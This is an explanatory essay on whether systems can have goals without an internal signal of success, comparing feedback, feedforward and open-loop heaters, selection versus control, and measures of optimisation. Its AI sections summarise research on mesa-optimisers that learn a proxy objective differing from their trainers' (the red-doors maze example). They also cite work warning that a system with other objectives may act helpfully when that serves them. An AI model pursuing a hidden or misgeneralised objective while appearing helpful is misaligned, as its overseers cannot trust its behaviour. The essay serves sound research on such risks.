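# Can a system have goals without any internal signal of success?

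## What a goal is, and five things a signal of success can be

A system is goal-directed if its behaviour aims at some outcome. A swallow flying south is goal-directed, and so is a torpedo homing in on a ship. A river running down to the sea is not, on most accounts. Biologists, philosophers and engineers argued for much of the twentieth century about what makes the difference. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have recently joined the argument because they want to know whether the systems they build pursue goals, and which ones.

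One answer, which dates from the 1940s, is that a system has a goal only if something inside it registers how well it is doing. A thermostat measures the room's temperature, for example, and a person hanging a picture steps back to look at it. This answer is plausible, but "registering how well it is doing" can mean several different things, and a system can have one of them without the rest. Household heating illustrates some of these differences.

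### Three heaters

Suppose three identical rooms each have an electric heater meant to hold the room at 20 degrees. Each room loses heat at a rate of L times the difference between the inside and outside temperatures, where L measures how leaky the room is. With the window shut, L = 1. So when it is 0 degrees outside, a room at 20 degrees loses 20 units of heat an hour, and its heater must supply the same amount to hold it there. The temperature settles where supply equals loss.

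The open-loop heater has no sensor and always gives 18 units. The feedforward heater has one sensor, on the outside wall of the house, and gives 20 minus the sensor's reading, so it gives 20 units at 0 degrees and 30 units at minus 10. The feedback heater has its sensor in the room and gives 9 times the gap between 20 degrees and the room temperature. In a room at 18 degrees it gives 9 × 2 = 18 units, and in a room at 20 it gives nothing.

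The rooms settle at these temperatures:

| Conditions | Open-loop | Feedforward | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees outside, window shut (L = 1) | 18 | 20 | 18 |
| −10 degrees outside, window shut (L = 1) | 8 | 20 | 17 |
| 0 degrees outside, window open (L = 2) | 9 | 10 | 16.4 |

For the two heaters with no sensor in the room, the final room temperature is the outside temperature plus the heater's output divided by L. The feedback heater's output depends on the room temperature, so the final temperature T satisfies 9 × (20 − T) = L × (T − outside). With an outside temperature of 0 and L = 1, this gives 180 − 9T = T, so T = 18.

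The feedforward heater never measures the room's temperature, but it performs best, with no error, until somebody opens a window. Its rule is exactly right for a house where L = 1, and the designer has in effect built that fact into it. With the window open, the room loses heat twice as fast, but the heater still supplies 20 units, so the room stays at 10 degrees. The heater's internal state is the same in both cases, since its sensor reads 0 whether the window is open or closed. If better insulation lowers L to 0.5, the same heater warms the room to 40 degrees, while the feedback heater brings it to about 18.9.

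In their textbook *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2006) call a system closed-loop when its parts influence one another in a cycle, and open-loop when something breaks the cycle. Control engineers generally use "feedback" to mean adjusting an action in response to its measured result, and "feedforward" to mean measuring a disturbance before it has affected the system and acting to cancel it. Åström and Murray point out that feedforward requires a good model of the process. Some engineers classify feedforward as open-loop control because the controller receives no measurement of the result. It helps to keep the two separate, because a heater with an outdoor sensor responds to its surroundings and a heater with no sensor doesn't. "Open-loop" can then be reserved for a fixed sequence of outputs with no observation along the way.

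All three are commercially available. A boiler on a plain timer is open-loop. The consumer organisation Which? describes weather compensation, which adjusts a boiler's output using an outdoor temperature sensor, and load compensation, which adjusts it to reach the temperature set on the room thermostat. It also lists smart controls that detect an open window.

The feedback heater falls slightly short of the target in every row of the table. The shortfall is L × (20 − outside) / (9 + L). Raising the multiplier from 9 to 99 cuts the shortfall on a 0-degree day from 2 degrees to 0.2, but no finite multiplier removes it, because this heater gives heat only when the room is too cold. Åström and Murray describe the standard fix, which is to make the output depend on the error added up over time, so that if the temperature settles, it settles on the target.

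Even so, an error has to come first. Conant and Ashby (1970) generalized this to regulators in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. A regulator that works from errors gets information about a disturbance only through the disturbance's effect on the outcome. If the outcome never varied, the regulator would have nothing to respond to, so some variation has to remain. A regulator that detects the cause of the disturbance directly doesn't have this limit and can in principle be perfect.

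Their example is a cow, whose brain has a centre that raises heat production when its blood cools. Yet when ice-cold air blows past the animal, a sensitive thermometer in the brain records a rise with no fall beforehand, because nerves in the skin have detected the cold and the body has already responded. Conant and Ashby call control by error "a primitive and demonstrably inferior method of regulation". Judging by the heaters, this seems a little harsh. "In principle" is an important qualification, since the regulator has to detect every cause that matters, and the feedforward heater has no sensor for windows. The cow still has the error-driven reflex as a backup.

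### Ending in an outcome and being directed at it

Success does not determine which of these heaters, if any, has the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees. On a day when it is 0 degrees outside, the open-loop heater and the feedback heater both use 18 units of heat to hold the room at 18 degrees, so an observer who saw only that day could not tell them apart.

A goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour is directed at, not just one it ends in. Two examples from *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) show the difference. A marble rolling down the side of a bowl comes to rest at the bottom every time, but hardly anyone would say the marble has a goal. A salmon swimming home to the stream where it hatched may find that the stream has dried up, in which case its behaviour was directed at an outcome it could not reach.

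Some AI researchers have built the same separation into a measurement. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a language model's performance on a task with what it could achieve by fully using its capabilities. A score of 1 means full use and 0 means random performance, so a weak model that does all it can and still falls short scores 1. The opposite case, in which a system gets good results without having the goal people hoped for, is more worrying for safety. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that successful behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good objectives as systems grow more capable, because a system with other objectives may behave helpfully when doing so serves them.

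It is hard to say what "directed" requires, and short definitions tend to rely on words that are just as unclear. The wiki of the online forum LessWrong defines a goal as a world-state that an agent tries to achieve, but "tries" is no clearer than "directed". The entry describes agents that represent a desired state, compare it with the current one and plan how to reach it. It also allows for "implicit" goal-directedness in agents that don't explicitly represent a goal but whose behaviour makes their environment converge on some state. Under this broader definition, it is not obvious what excludes the marble, apart from a prior decision that marbles are not agents.

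*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) is one of the founding papers of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. The paper calls behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". It concedes that this phrase is vague, and its examples are more helpful. A clock serves its designer's purpose, but its movement has no final condition to arrive at. People use guns for purposes, but they can equally well fire them at random, so attaining a goal is not intrinsic to the gun. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism, however, is purposeful in its own right.

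The gun is an awkward precedent for the heaters. The number 20 is in both the feedback and feedforward rules because a designer wanted 20 degrees. Presumably someone also chose the open-loop heater's 18 units with a room in mind. The dispute is over whether the device itself has a goal, since nobody doubts that its designer had one.

Okasha takes seriously the possibility that people merely project goal-directedness onto the world. A tadpole growing into a frog, a migrating salmon and a person writing an article may have nothing in common except that they strike people in a similar way. He thinks goal-directedness is an objective feature of the world only if such processes share something in their internal mechanism, and his best candidate is an inner representation of the goal that helps produce the behaviour. But a representation of a goal is not by itself a signal of success. The 20 inside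 the feedforward heater arguably represents the target temperature, but nothing in the heater compares it with the temperature of the room.

AI research is divided in the same way. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) distinguishes behavioural approaches, which look for goals in what a system does, from mechanistic approaches, which look for them in what is inside it, and finds problems with the assumptions behind both.

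A system's policy is the rule that maps what it has observed to what it does next. Every heater has one, including the open-loop heater, whose policy gives the same output whatever happens. "Plan" is a looser word. The roboticist LaValle (2020), in *A plan*, says a plan may be just a sequence of actions. When nobody can predict the future states, it can specify actions as a function of the state, and when nobody can measure the state, as a function of the information received so far. LaValle (2020), in *Planning to Plan*, notes that control theorists sometimes call a plan a policy or a control law. This overlap can mislead, because a list of ten movements written the night before and a rule that uses a sensor reading at every step are both plans, but the list cannot respond to anything that happens in the morning.

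### Five kinds of signal

An internal signal of success is any state inside a system that varies with how well the system is doing, or would do, at reaching an outcome. The feedforward heater's outdoor reading does not qualify, because it varies with how hard the room is to heat. When it is 0 degrees outside, the reading is 0 whether the room is at 20 degrees or at 10.

The most familiar kind is an *error signal*, the measured difference between the present state and a target state. The feedback heater uses one. *Top-Down Causation by Information Control* (2007) describes the general arrangement, in which a comparator determines the difference between the system's state and the goal, then sends a signal that activates the controller. This arrangement regulates blood pressure as well as room temperature. A thermostatic radiator valve has an error signal without using electronics or comparing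 courses of action. A plug of wax expands as the room warms and pushes a pin that gradually closes the valve. The pin's position represents the gap between the room's temperature and the setting.

That takes an *option score*, a rating given to a candidate action or plan before the system chooses one. For example, a website that plans printable driving routes estimates the journey time for many routes and shows the fastest. If the driver takes a wrong turn after printing the route, the website can't detect it, so it has option scores but no error signal. The scores are for journeys that nobody has made yet, which is why the definition above has to include how well a system *would* do. Option scores go naturally with selection, in which a system generates candidates and keeps the best, while error signals go with control, in which a system adjusts its actions during the one course of events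 that actually happens.

A *success estimate* is a running prediction of how likely or how good the final outcome is. For example, many electric cars display a forecast of the charge that will remain on arrival, which drops when the car climbs a hill or meets a headwind. This differs from an error signal, which measures how far the system is from its target now. A car a hundred miles from home is far from its target but may still be very likely to get there. If the road has no turnings, there are no alternative routes to compare, so the car has a success estimate without an option score. If the forecast feeds only the display, it also has no effect on the motor, which runs the same way whether the forecast is 30 per cent or below zero, and the driver has to make any correction.

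The same set of numbers can supply both success estimates and option scores. A simple learning program for noughts and crosses keeps a table of its estimated chance of winning from every position. The estimate is 1 where it has three in a row, 0 where it can no longer win, and initially 0.5 everywhere else. The entry for the current position is a success estimate. The entries for the positions it could move to next are option scores, and the program usually picks the move with the highest score. Which kind of signal a number is depends on what it represents and how the system uses it.

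An electric kettle has a *completion test*, a check for whether the system has reached the goal and can stop. When the water boils, steam trips a switch that turns the kettle off. Until then the element runs at full power, whether the water is at 30 degrees or 95, and nothing registers how far it is from boiling, so the kettle has no graded error signal. The radiator valve has an error signal but no completion test, because the room will cool again after it reaches its setting and the valve has to keep regulating it.

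People easily confuse an error signal with a completion signal, because error signals stop when the system reaches its target. *Top-Down Causation by Information Control* treats the end of error signals from the comparator as evidence that the outcome satisfies the goal. But an activity stops when the signals do only if something in the system responds by ending it. According to Okasha, the biologist Ernst Mayr thought it characteristic of goal-directed processes that reaching the endpoint causes them to stop. This fits a salmon's journey better than the regulation of body temperature, though Mayr listed both as examples. Some machines that appear to test for completion only have a timer. A basic washing machine, for example, stops at the end of its programme whether or not the shirts are clean.

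A *training signal* is a reward, a loss (a numerical penalty for mistakes) or a selection pressure that shaped the system. Unlike the other four, it may no longer exist when the system acts. For example, natural selection favoured animals that protected their eyes by blinking when an insect approached. The blink reflex has no option score, since it fires without rating the alternatives. A machine-learning system may be similar if its makers switch off its training before they release it. In both cases the training signal explains why the system behaves as it does, but it is not a state inside the system that varies with how the present attempt is going. It could be an internal signal of success in the full sense only if learning continues during the action.

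The training signal can also be about a different outcome from the one the behaviour tracks. Freshwater plankton move up and down through the water during the day. The philosopher Larry Wright held that their goal is to keep the light around them constant, and that the movement's function is to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha accepts that function and goal can differ here but corrects the biology: light is the main cue the plankton respond to, and the movement was more likely selected for something correlated with light, such as avoiding predators. If it was avoiding predators, then selection for that outcome produced behaviour that tracks light.

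### The argument that a goal needs a signal

Rosenblueth and colleagues argued that behaviour needs guidance to reach a goal, and that for this "some signals from the goal are necessary at some time". Filling in the steps and making the reasoning somewhat stricter gives an argument with three premises.

1. Having a goal means that behaviour is directed at an outcome.
2. Behaviour is directed at an outcome only if it would change when it was failing to reach it.
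3. Behaviour can change in that way only if something inside the system registers how things are going.

Therefore no system has a goal without an internal signal of success.

This argument is stricter than the earlier one, whose words "at some time" would allow a signal that arrived before the action began. Premise 2 requires a change in response to failure. The feedforward heater raises its output on a colder day, which looks like responsiveness, but when the window is open and the room is at 10 degrees, its output stays at 20 units. Under the same conditions, the feedback heater raises its output from 18 units to nearly 33.

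Premise 1 does little more than restate what a goal is. Premise 2 expresses the suspicion that a system that would behave the same way whatever happened never had a goal. It is close to what philosophers call persistence, which means that a system makes compensating changes when something disturbs it. Premise 3 moves from what a system would do to what it must contain. Not everyone in the older debate accepted that feedback mattered so much. Okasha reports that Mayr allowed that feedback often helps a process reach its endpoint despite disturbances, but thought it only improved the precision of a process that was goal-directed for other reasons.

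Someone who denies premise 2 thinks behaviour can be directed at an outcome even if it would continue unchanged while failing, perhaps because of the plan or history that produced it. Someone who denies premise 3 thinks a system can correct a failing course without any internal state that registers the failure, perhaps because the structure of its body or the layout of its surroundings corrects it.

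## Selection and control as two kinds of optimisation

AI researchers often approach goals through optimisation. Roughly, a system optimises when it brings about outcomes that would otherwise be unlikely, and a system that optimises for an outcome seems to have that outcome as a goal. If optimising always involved rating how good things are or would be, there would be a much shorter argument that goals need an internal signal of success. Whether optimising involves such ratings depends on the kind of optimisation.

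### Measuring optimisation by its results

The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed to measure an optimiser by how small a target it hits. List the possible outcomes, rank them by preference, and count those at least as good as the one that came about. Then:

optimisation power = −log₂ (number of outcomes at least as good ÷ number of possible outcomes)

Optimisation power is measured in bits, and each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one reached. If that share is 1 in 1,024, the power is 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. In a smaller example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a system reaches the second best of eight outcomes, so 2 in 8 are at least as good and the power is 2 bits.

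To apply this measure to the three heaters, suppose the possible outcomes are the whole-number temperatures from 0 to 31 degrees, all equally likely without a heater, and people rank them by how close they are to 20. When it is 0 degrees outside and the window is shut, the feedforward heater reaches exactly 20, the best of the 32 outcomes, and scores 5 bits. The open-loop and feedback heaters both reach 18. Five temperatures are at least as good as that (18 to 22), so each scores about 2.7 bits. They score the same because the formula doesn't include how a heater reaches its outcome. The score also depends on which outcomes are counted as possible, so extending the list to 63 degrees would give every heater one more bit with no change to the heaters.

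Yudkowsky didn't think a narrow outcome was enough to justify talk of preferences. His example is a coin that always comes up heads, which we can describe without adding that it wants to. Calling something an optimiser is useful when an observer can predict the outcome but not the steps. LessWrong's entry *Optimization* (2026), which Yudkowsky edited, therefore calls optimisation "a viewpoint we take on a process". It is easier to predict that the chess program Stockfish will win a game than to predict its next move. The opposite is true of a ball rolling down a complicated mountain. An observer who follows the local slope can work out which pit the ball will get stuck in, while one who assumes it is heading for the bottom will get this wrong. This seems a sensible test of when to call something an optimiser, but it depends on what the observer knows and doesn't establish what the system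 contains.

### A search algorithm and a missile

Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, objected that the "space of possibilities" in this measure can be two different things. Simulated annealing, a standard optimisation algorithm, repeatedly builds and scores candidate solutions, then outputs a single choice. It could have built any option in the space, and its user can compare the final choice with a random one. A heat-seeking missile, by contrast, uses sensors and fins to steer through a single flight. The other paths it might have taken exist only in someone's account of what could have happened.

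Demski calls the algorithm's kind of optimisation "selection" and the missile's kind "control". Measuring the power of a selection process is fairly objective, because the analyst can inspect the options and the function that rates them. For a control process such as the missile, the analyst has to decide which alternative flights to count and what the missile would have done unguided. The analyst often has to supply the preferences too, since the missile may not contain any.

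A program can achieve about 10 bits of optimisation without any skill by generating 1,024 random options, scoring each one and keeping the best. The missile can't do this because it has only one flight, so it has to use partial information to correct its course as it flies.

Demski discusses five examples, from the least to the most agent-like. Sorted by the kinds of signal they have, they look like this:

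| System | Signals while it acts | What shaped it |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | None | A designer's search among possible closures |
| Thermostat | Error signal | A designer |
| Plant | Many error signals | Natural selection |
| Guided missile | Error signal, and a completion test if it has a proximity fuse | Engineers |
| Chess program | Option scores, success estimate, completion test | Programmers, and in some cases training on games |

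The plant has an error signal only in a loose sense. A shoot bends towards a window because its shaded side grows faster than its lit side, until the light on both sides is even. The difference in light acts as an error signal, but the plant doesn't seem to store a target to compare it with. Demski makes a similar point about thermostat-like devices in general, that with enough sensors and actuators, no single part of the device has to represent what it is steering towards.

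A guided missile could have a simple model of where its target is and steer by a formula, though Demski is unsure whether real missiles work this way. Such a missile would represent its objective and calculate how to reach it without ever comparing two courses of action.

The chess program rates many possible moves before it makes one. Its rating of the current position is a success estimate, and its check for checkmate is a completion test. It has no obvious error signal, because it doesn't measure how far the position is from checkmate. It is also a controller, because each game happens once and every move affects the result.

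### Four ways to draw the line

This contrast is surprisingly hard to define, and Demski tries several definitions that don't quite work. One is that selection gets perfect feedback and control doesn't, because a missile's success can be measured only when it is too late to change course. But Demski counts stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, as selection, even though it works from noisy estimates. Chess programs also count, although they rely on rough evaluations because they can't follow every line of play to the end. And a thermostat with a perfect thermometer would still be a controller. The definition is partly right, though. As testing each option takes more resources, a search process can run fewer trials, and in the limit it has to produce one good answer on its only attempt, as a missile does.

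One possible way to distinguish selection from control is by whether one choice affects the next. Scoring one route on a map doesn't change the length of another, while a missile that turns left changes which turns it can make next. The multi-armed bandit is a counterexample. In this problem, a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown odds, and playing one machine doesn't change the odds on any of them. Demski still calls this a control problem, because the gambler wins or loses real money on every play and has to weigh trying unfamiliar machines against sticking with the best one so far.

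That suggests a third distinction, between offline processes, where only the end result matters, and online ones, where every step does. It doesn't matter if gradient descent goes through millions of useless networks on the way to a good one, but few engineers would let it do so on a live website. Demski thinks this is the best definition so far, but offers evolution as a counterexample. Natural selection is supposed to be a clear case of selection, yet its trials are the lives of real organisms, and they aren't preparation for a final output. Some readers concluded instead that natural selection had always been a poor example of selection.

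The last possibility is that "selection" and "control" describe ways of looking at a system. Calling a process selection is a claim about its internal workings, that it has options and evaluates them, while calling it control is mostly a claim about how effective it is. But people can analyse either kind of process in either way. Someone who asks how a trained network will do on new data is treating the training algorithm as if it had only one attempt in the real world. A decision theorist can analyse a missile as if it had beliefs and options. On this view, the distinction classifies analyses rather than systems, and both kinds of analysis suit a chess program. Demski ends the post "still somewhat confused" about the issue.

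Whether a system has an internal signal, though, doesn't depend on our viewpoint. Calling a chess program a selector may be a matter of convenience, but the program does store scores for its moves in memory, and a thermostat has no such scores however we describe it.

### Searches inside controllers, and the reverse

Capable machines usually combine selection and control. According to Demski, the best known way to build a powerful controller is to put a search inside it. The search needs a model of the surroundings, and it can only find options that are good according to that model. If a satnav's map doesn't show that a bridge has closed, the satnav can succeed at selection by finding the best route on the map, but fail at control by leaving the driver on the wrong side of a river.

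Searches also produce controllers. A designer could find the feedback heater's multiplier by simulating a hundred values and keeping the one that works best, and the finished heater would contain none of the scores from those simulations. Searches can also contain controllers. When evaluations are slow, a search algorithm has to choose what to try next, and it can't recover the time lost on a bad guess. Demski gives the example of a family of algorithms that model which options tend to score well and use that model to choose what to test next. In principle, such an algorithm could plan its trials by running another search on the model.

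Wentworth (2021), in *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map*, thinks it is usually more useful to ask where the search takes place. Suppose someone has a pile of rocks and wants the heaviest one that doesn't outweigh a reference weight. They can use a balance scale, throwing out each rock that is heavier than the reference and keeping any other rock that is heavier than the best so far. Or they can weigh every rock first, enter the weights in a spreadsheet and run the same steps on the numbers. The spreadsheet takes more work and can go wrong in more ways, for example if the scale drifts or nobody labelled the rocks, but they can reuse it for other problems. If it lists 1,000 rocks in order of weight, finding the best match for a new reference takes about ten comparisons.

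Wentworth puts route planners on the map side, and thermostats, missiles and water flowing downhill on the territory side. His main argument is that alternatives that never happen can exist only in a model, so a well-defined space of options belongs to the map. This seems right about missiles. But the balance scale shows that a system can score options without a map. It rates real rocks against each other before anyone chooses one, and nobody learns their weights. Flowing water doesn't rate anything, although it is also on the territory side.

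### A definition built on search

Demski was responding to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which had recently restricted the word "optimiser" to selection. The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through a space of possible outputs, plans, policies or the like for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Whether a system is an optimiser therefore depends on the algorithm it runs, and behaviour that happens to maximise something isn't enough.

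Training a neural network is a search for settings that do well on an objective the programmers chose. Hubinger and colleagues argue that this search might find a mesa-optimiser, their term for a network that runs a search of its own, and that its objective might differ from the programmers'. Suppose programmers reward a network for reaching doors, in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to look for doors or for red things, and it would behave the same way in either case until someone put it in a maze with blue doors and other red objects.

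The definition excludes bottle caps and typical image classifiers. It also excludes most plants, which on this account follow rules of thumb that evolution selected in advance. As Demski reads it, the definition excludes even a missile that has a model of the world and an objective represented within it, if the missile steers by formula. Hubinger and colleagues use "purpose" for what something has optimised a system to do and "goal" for what the system itself optimises for, so in their terms a system has a goal only if it scores options.

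The reason for the narrow definition is that Hubinger and colleagues expect a system that computes its output from an objective to keep serving that objective in unfamiliar conditions, where a fixed rule may stop working. The feedforward heater's rule does fail when somebody opens a window. But a heater that searched through possible outputs, using the same assumption about how leaky the house is, would choose the same 20 units and fail in the same way, because search helps only as far as the model it relies on is right. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary, or sufficient, for the kind of coherent objective that worries them.

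Demski first replied that systems seem to become agent-like somewhere before they start to search. Demski (2021), in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, went further, arguing that two systems that steer equally well towards a bad outcome are equally worrying, whether or not one of them searches. Demski also argued that "search" has no clear boundary. At one end is brute force, which tries everything. Next come searches with good rules of thumb, then methods such as binary search, which still go step by step but exploit the structure of the problem, then calculus, decision trees and finally lookup tables. Demski suggests not drawing a line and worrying about everything on the list that steers effectively.

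Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, pointed out that this includes any highly competent policy. Demski responded by excluding systems that are totally "myopic", such as a question-answering program that doesn't steer the world towards any outcome, but he wasn't sure how to define myopia. Adam Shimi, who has written about goal-directedness, suggested thinking of inner optimisers as goal-directed systems. That may well identify the right systems to worry about, but it can't help explain what a goal is, because it starts from the idea of goal-directedness.

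Demski also considers making the explicit representation of an objective the dividing line, whether or not the system searches. A system that doesn't recognise some goal as the pattern behind its own strategy arguably doesn't have that goal "in a mechanistic sense". This criterion separates representing an objective from scoring options against it, which the 2019 definition combines. A system solving school algebra problems, for example, can represent an objective without scoring options against it.

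### Finding the best option without scoring any

Suppose two heaters in adjoining rooms run at levels x and y, and the combined cost in fuel and discomfort is:

C = 2x² + 2xy + 3y² − 8x − 14y + 30

A selector could work out C for all 16 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 3 and keep the pair with the lowest value. That pair is x = 1 and y = 2, where C = 12.

Calculus gets there without trying any pairs. This function is shaped like a bowl, and at the bottom of a bowl the slope is zero in both directions. Setting the two slopes to zero gives:

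4x + 2y = 8

2x + 6y = 14

Subtracting half the first equation from the second leaves 5y = 10, so y = 2, and therefore x = 1.

A program that solves the problem this way represents the objective as the numbers 2, 2, 3, −8 and −14, and it outputs the best possible option. But it never computes the value of C for any option, not even the value of 12 for the one it outputs. So it has no option score, and no other state in it tracks how good its answer is. If somebody multiplies C by −1, the equations still have the solution x = 1, y = 2, which is now the worst possible pair. The program will still return it, unless a programmer has added a check on the shape of the function. The answer to the original problem is good because somebody knew that the function was a bowl, much as the feedforward heater relies on its designer's assumption that the window is shut.

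Gauss–Jordan elimination is the systematic version of this method for any number of linear equations. In a 2022 discussion on LessWrong, one participant used "search" for processes that evaluate many candidates and return the best, and thought it would be strange to apply the word to Gauss–Jordan elimination, which computes the solution directly. Another defined a search by what it accomplishes, as a process that can take any problem from a broad class and return something that solves it or scores well. The first participant pointed out that elimination looks like a search on that definition, and the disagreement turned out to be largely about words. A third person objected that the broad definition would include lookup tables. The reply was that it excludes methods that work for only a few problems.

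Another suggestion was that the evaluation happens earlier. Someone who solves a problem by algebra first has to recognise the type of problem, recall the method and judge that it will work, so they evaluate a method even if they don't evaluate any answers. This is plausible for a mathematician, who might have chosen a different method, but it doesn't apply to a program that has only one method.

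Control engineers are used to systems that don't need to search for the best action. If a hot tub is too cold, leaving the heater on warms it fastest, so the controller doesn't need to compare patterns of switching it on and off. As Wentworth notes, a controller can minimise an expected cost under some model without representing the model or optimising over it, since somebody else may have done the mathematics beforehand.

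### Wanted states and selected behaviour

Economists and philosophers usually represent a goal as a utility function, which gives a number to every possible state of the world. Ngo (2026), in *On Goal-Models*, doubts that people's goals consist of such ratings and suggests that a goal is more like a model of the world as one wants it to be. An architect with a cathedral in mind can keep moving the building towards that ideal even if they can't say how far some other cathedral falls short of it, or which gambles between two cathedrals they would accept. Ngo compares this to a rocket that keeps checking whether it is on track without ever calculating how bad it would be to miss in each direction.

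Ngo calls the idea "fairly inchoate" and thinks it works best close to the goal. A student who hopes to run a major company is too far from that goal to steer towards it, and must first select the plan most likely to succeed. Even then, Ngo suspects that the standard for selecting comes from another control process, in which people keep adjusting their lives to fit their idea of themselves. One commenter objected that the student's choice is itself control in Demski's sense, because the student will live only one career. A dancer who learns half a dozen dances and lets a coach pick the best is closer to selection. Both descriptions of the student can be right, because the student searches among imagined plans as part of controlling a single career.

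If Ngo is right, some goals work by comparison with a desired state, which is closer to an error signal than to an option score. But option scores may not disappear altogether. An architect who asks which of two next steps would bring a cathedral closer to the ideal is still rating options, even without scoring every possible cathedral. A comment under the post describes a case with no utility function at all, in which a network acts towards a win by predicting what a winning player would do next.

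Douglas (2026), in *Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive*, makes a distinction that sounds like Demski's but classifies some cases differently. When something is very good at achieving an outcome, predictions about how to achieve it may guide its behaviour, or a process may have selected the behaviour because it achieved the outcome before. A hacker predicts what will get past a security system, whereas bacteria become resistant to antibiotics because the vulnerable ones die. Douglas's example of prediction in games is a tree search for Connect Four, which Demski would class as selection. In terms of signals, Douglas's predictive systems rate possibilities while they are deciding, whereas selected systems may have had a signal only during training.

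Confusing the two can mislead people about how a system will behave in new conditions. Douglas argues that a predictive system will keep pursuing its goal there, as far as its model of the world allows, while selected behaviour tends to carry over badly. Someone who mistakes selected behaviour for prediction may also see an intention that isn't there, or underrate how much optimisation has gone into a system because it now does little visible computation. Most interesting cases combine the two. The game-playing program AlphaZero, for example, trains its policy on the results of its own searches.

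Douglas counts gradient descent as selective, but one reader questioned this because it has no pool of candidates and rejects nothing. Another replied that it in effect picks among all the small steps it could take, using the slope of the loss to compare them. Much as with the bowl, though, the slope shows which way to go without anyone scoring the alternatives, although in practice gradient descent usually does compute a loss for each network it passes through. The lack of scored alternatives is a little awkward for Hubinger and colleagues, whose first example of an optimiser is a learning algorithm.

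Selection needs option scores by definition, because a system that generates options but can't rate them has no basis for keeping one. Control doesn't need them, although any controller can be described as if it scored its options. Hubinger and colleagues observe that even a bottle cap perfectly maximises the objective that gives 1 to whatever it does and 0 to everything else. Someone could write a function like that for the feedback heater, but the scores would be in the description, not in the heater. When it is 0 degrees outside, the heater contains a measured gap of 2 degrees.

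## Error signals and the case that goals require feedback

The founders of cybernetics argued that goals require feedback, and the measured gap in the feedback heater is the kind of signal they had in mind. Norbert Wiener came to this idea while working on anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project was not a success, but it led him to think of purposeful systems as ones that act to shrink the gap between the current state and an intended one. For the guns, this was the gap between the target and the exploding shells.

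Gunnery also supports premise 2 of the argument above, that behaviour is directed at an outcome only if the behaviour would change when it was failing to reach that outcome. A gunner who kept firing at the same patch of sky after the plane had left it would hardly seem to be aiming at the plane.

### The snake and the frog

Rosenblueth and colleagues sorted behaviour by a series of divisions. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy and passive if it doesn't, as when someone throws a stone. Active behaviour is either random or purposeful. Purposeful behaviour may or may not use feedback, and behaviour that uses feedback may or may not involve prediction. An amoeba just follows whatever it is reacting to, for example, while a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be.

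They used "feedback" to mean that the margin of error between an object and its goal controls what the object does. They defined it by the object's inputs and outputs, and deliberately left aside its internal structure. Concluding that something inside the object registers the error therefore requires a further step, premise 3.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" argues from voluntary action that purpose is real. Someone who lifts a glass of water to drink chooses to bring it to their mouth, but doesn't choose which muscles to contract, by how much or in what order. Something has to determine those details as the hand moves, and feedback is an obvious candidate.

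Rosenblueth and colleagues seem to contradict themselves. They wrote that all purposeful behaviour "may be considered to require negative feed-back", but one of their classes is purposeful behaviour without feedback. Their example is a snake striking at a frog. A nerve signal probably couldn't get from the snake's eye to its brain and on to its muscles in time to change the strike. They also mention a machine that someone has set to hit a glowing object, although the machine can't detect light.

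Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, suggests that "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) uses "feedback" in two senses. In the broad sense, a signal from the goal has to start a purposeful act. In the narrow sense, signals from the goal also have to steer the act as it happens. A snake striking at a frog has feedback only in the broad sense, because it must see the frog before it strikes but doesn't use signals from the frog to steer the strike. This reading fits the 1943 paper's remark that signals from the goal are necessary "at some time".

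This reading works for the snake but not for the machine, which never receives any signal from the glowing object. The person who aimed the machine presumably did, but that makes the machine like a gun, and Rosenblueth and colleagues denied that guns have purposes of their own. Throwing a stone at a moving target is also an awkward case. They listed it under prediction, which is a branch of feedback behaviour, but the thrower can't steer the stone after releasing it.

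More seriously, the paper doesn't support premise 2 on this reading. If the frog jumps just after the snake launches itself, the strike carries on unchanged. The snake uses the sight of the frog to aim its strike, much as the feedforward heater uses the outdoor sensor's reading to set its heat output, but neither signal registers how well the action is going.

A defender of premise 2 could reply that a strike is too small a unit to judge. A snake that misses the frog can strike again. On this view, each strike is one step in a hunt, and the hunt as a whole responds to failure.

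### Loops, perceptions and the limits of survival

The psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram built a theory of behaviour out of such loops in *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960). Their basic unit is "test-operate-test-exit", and their best-known example is hammering a nail. The carpenter checks whether the nail is flush with the wood, hits it if it isn't, checks again, and stops when it is. A loop like this needs only a test for completion and doesn't have to measure how far the nail sticks out. Each blow can be made without feedback, like the snake's strike, as long as the carpenter looks between blows.

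This is probably the best way to reconcile premise 2 with fast movements. It doesn't help with actions that allow no second attempt, such as throwing the only lifebelt to someone in the water.

The engineer and psychologist William Powers argued in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973) that organisms control what they perceive, and that their actions are only the means of doing so. Cruise control, which *The Things We Do* uses as an example of purposeful behaviour, illustrates this. A driver sets the speed at 65 miles per hour. The system opens the throttle when the car slows on a hill and closes it when the car speeds up on the way down. Someone watching only the throttle would see it move for no obvious reason, while the measured speed hardly changes.

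In a later paper, Powers placed the study of inner purposes between two extremes. One was B. F. Skinner's view that forces acting on a mechanism make it seem spontaneous and alive. The other was Abraham Maslow's view that people who have satisfied their basic needs respond to higher "metamotivations". An error signal is an attractive middle way because it is inside the organism but not mysterious. It also explains how very different movements can produce the same outcome.

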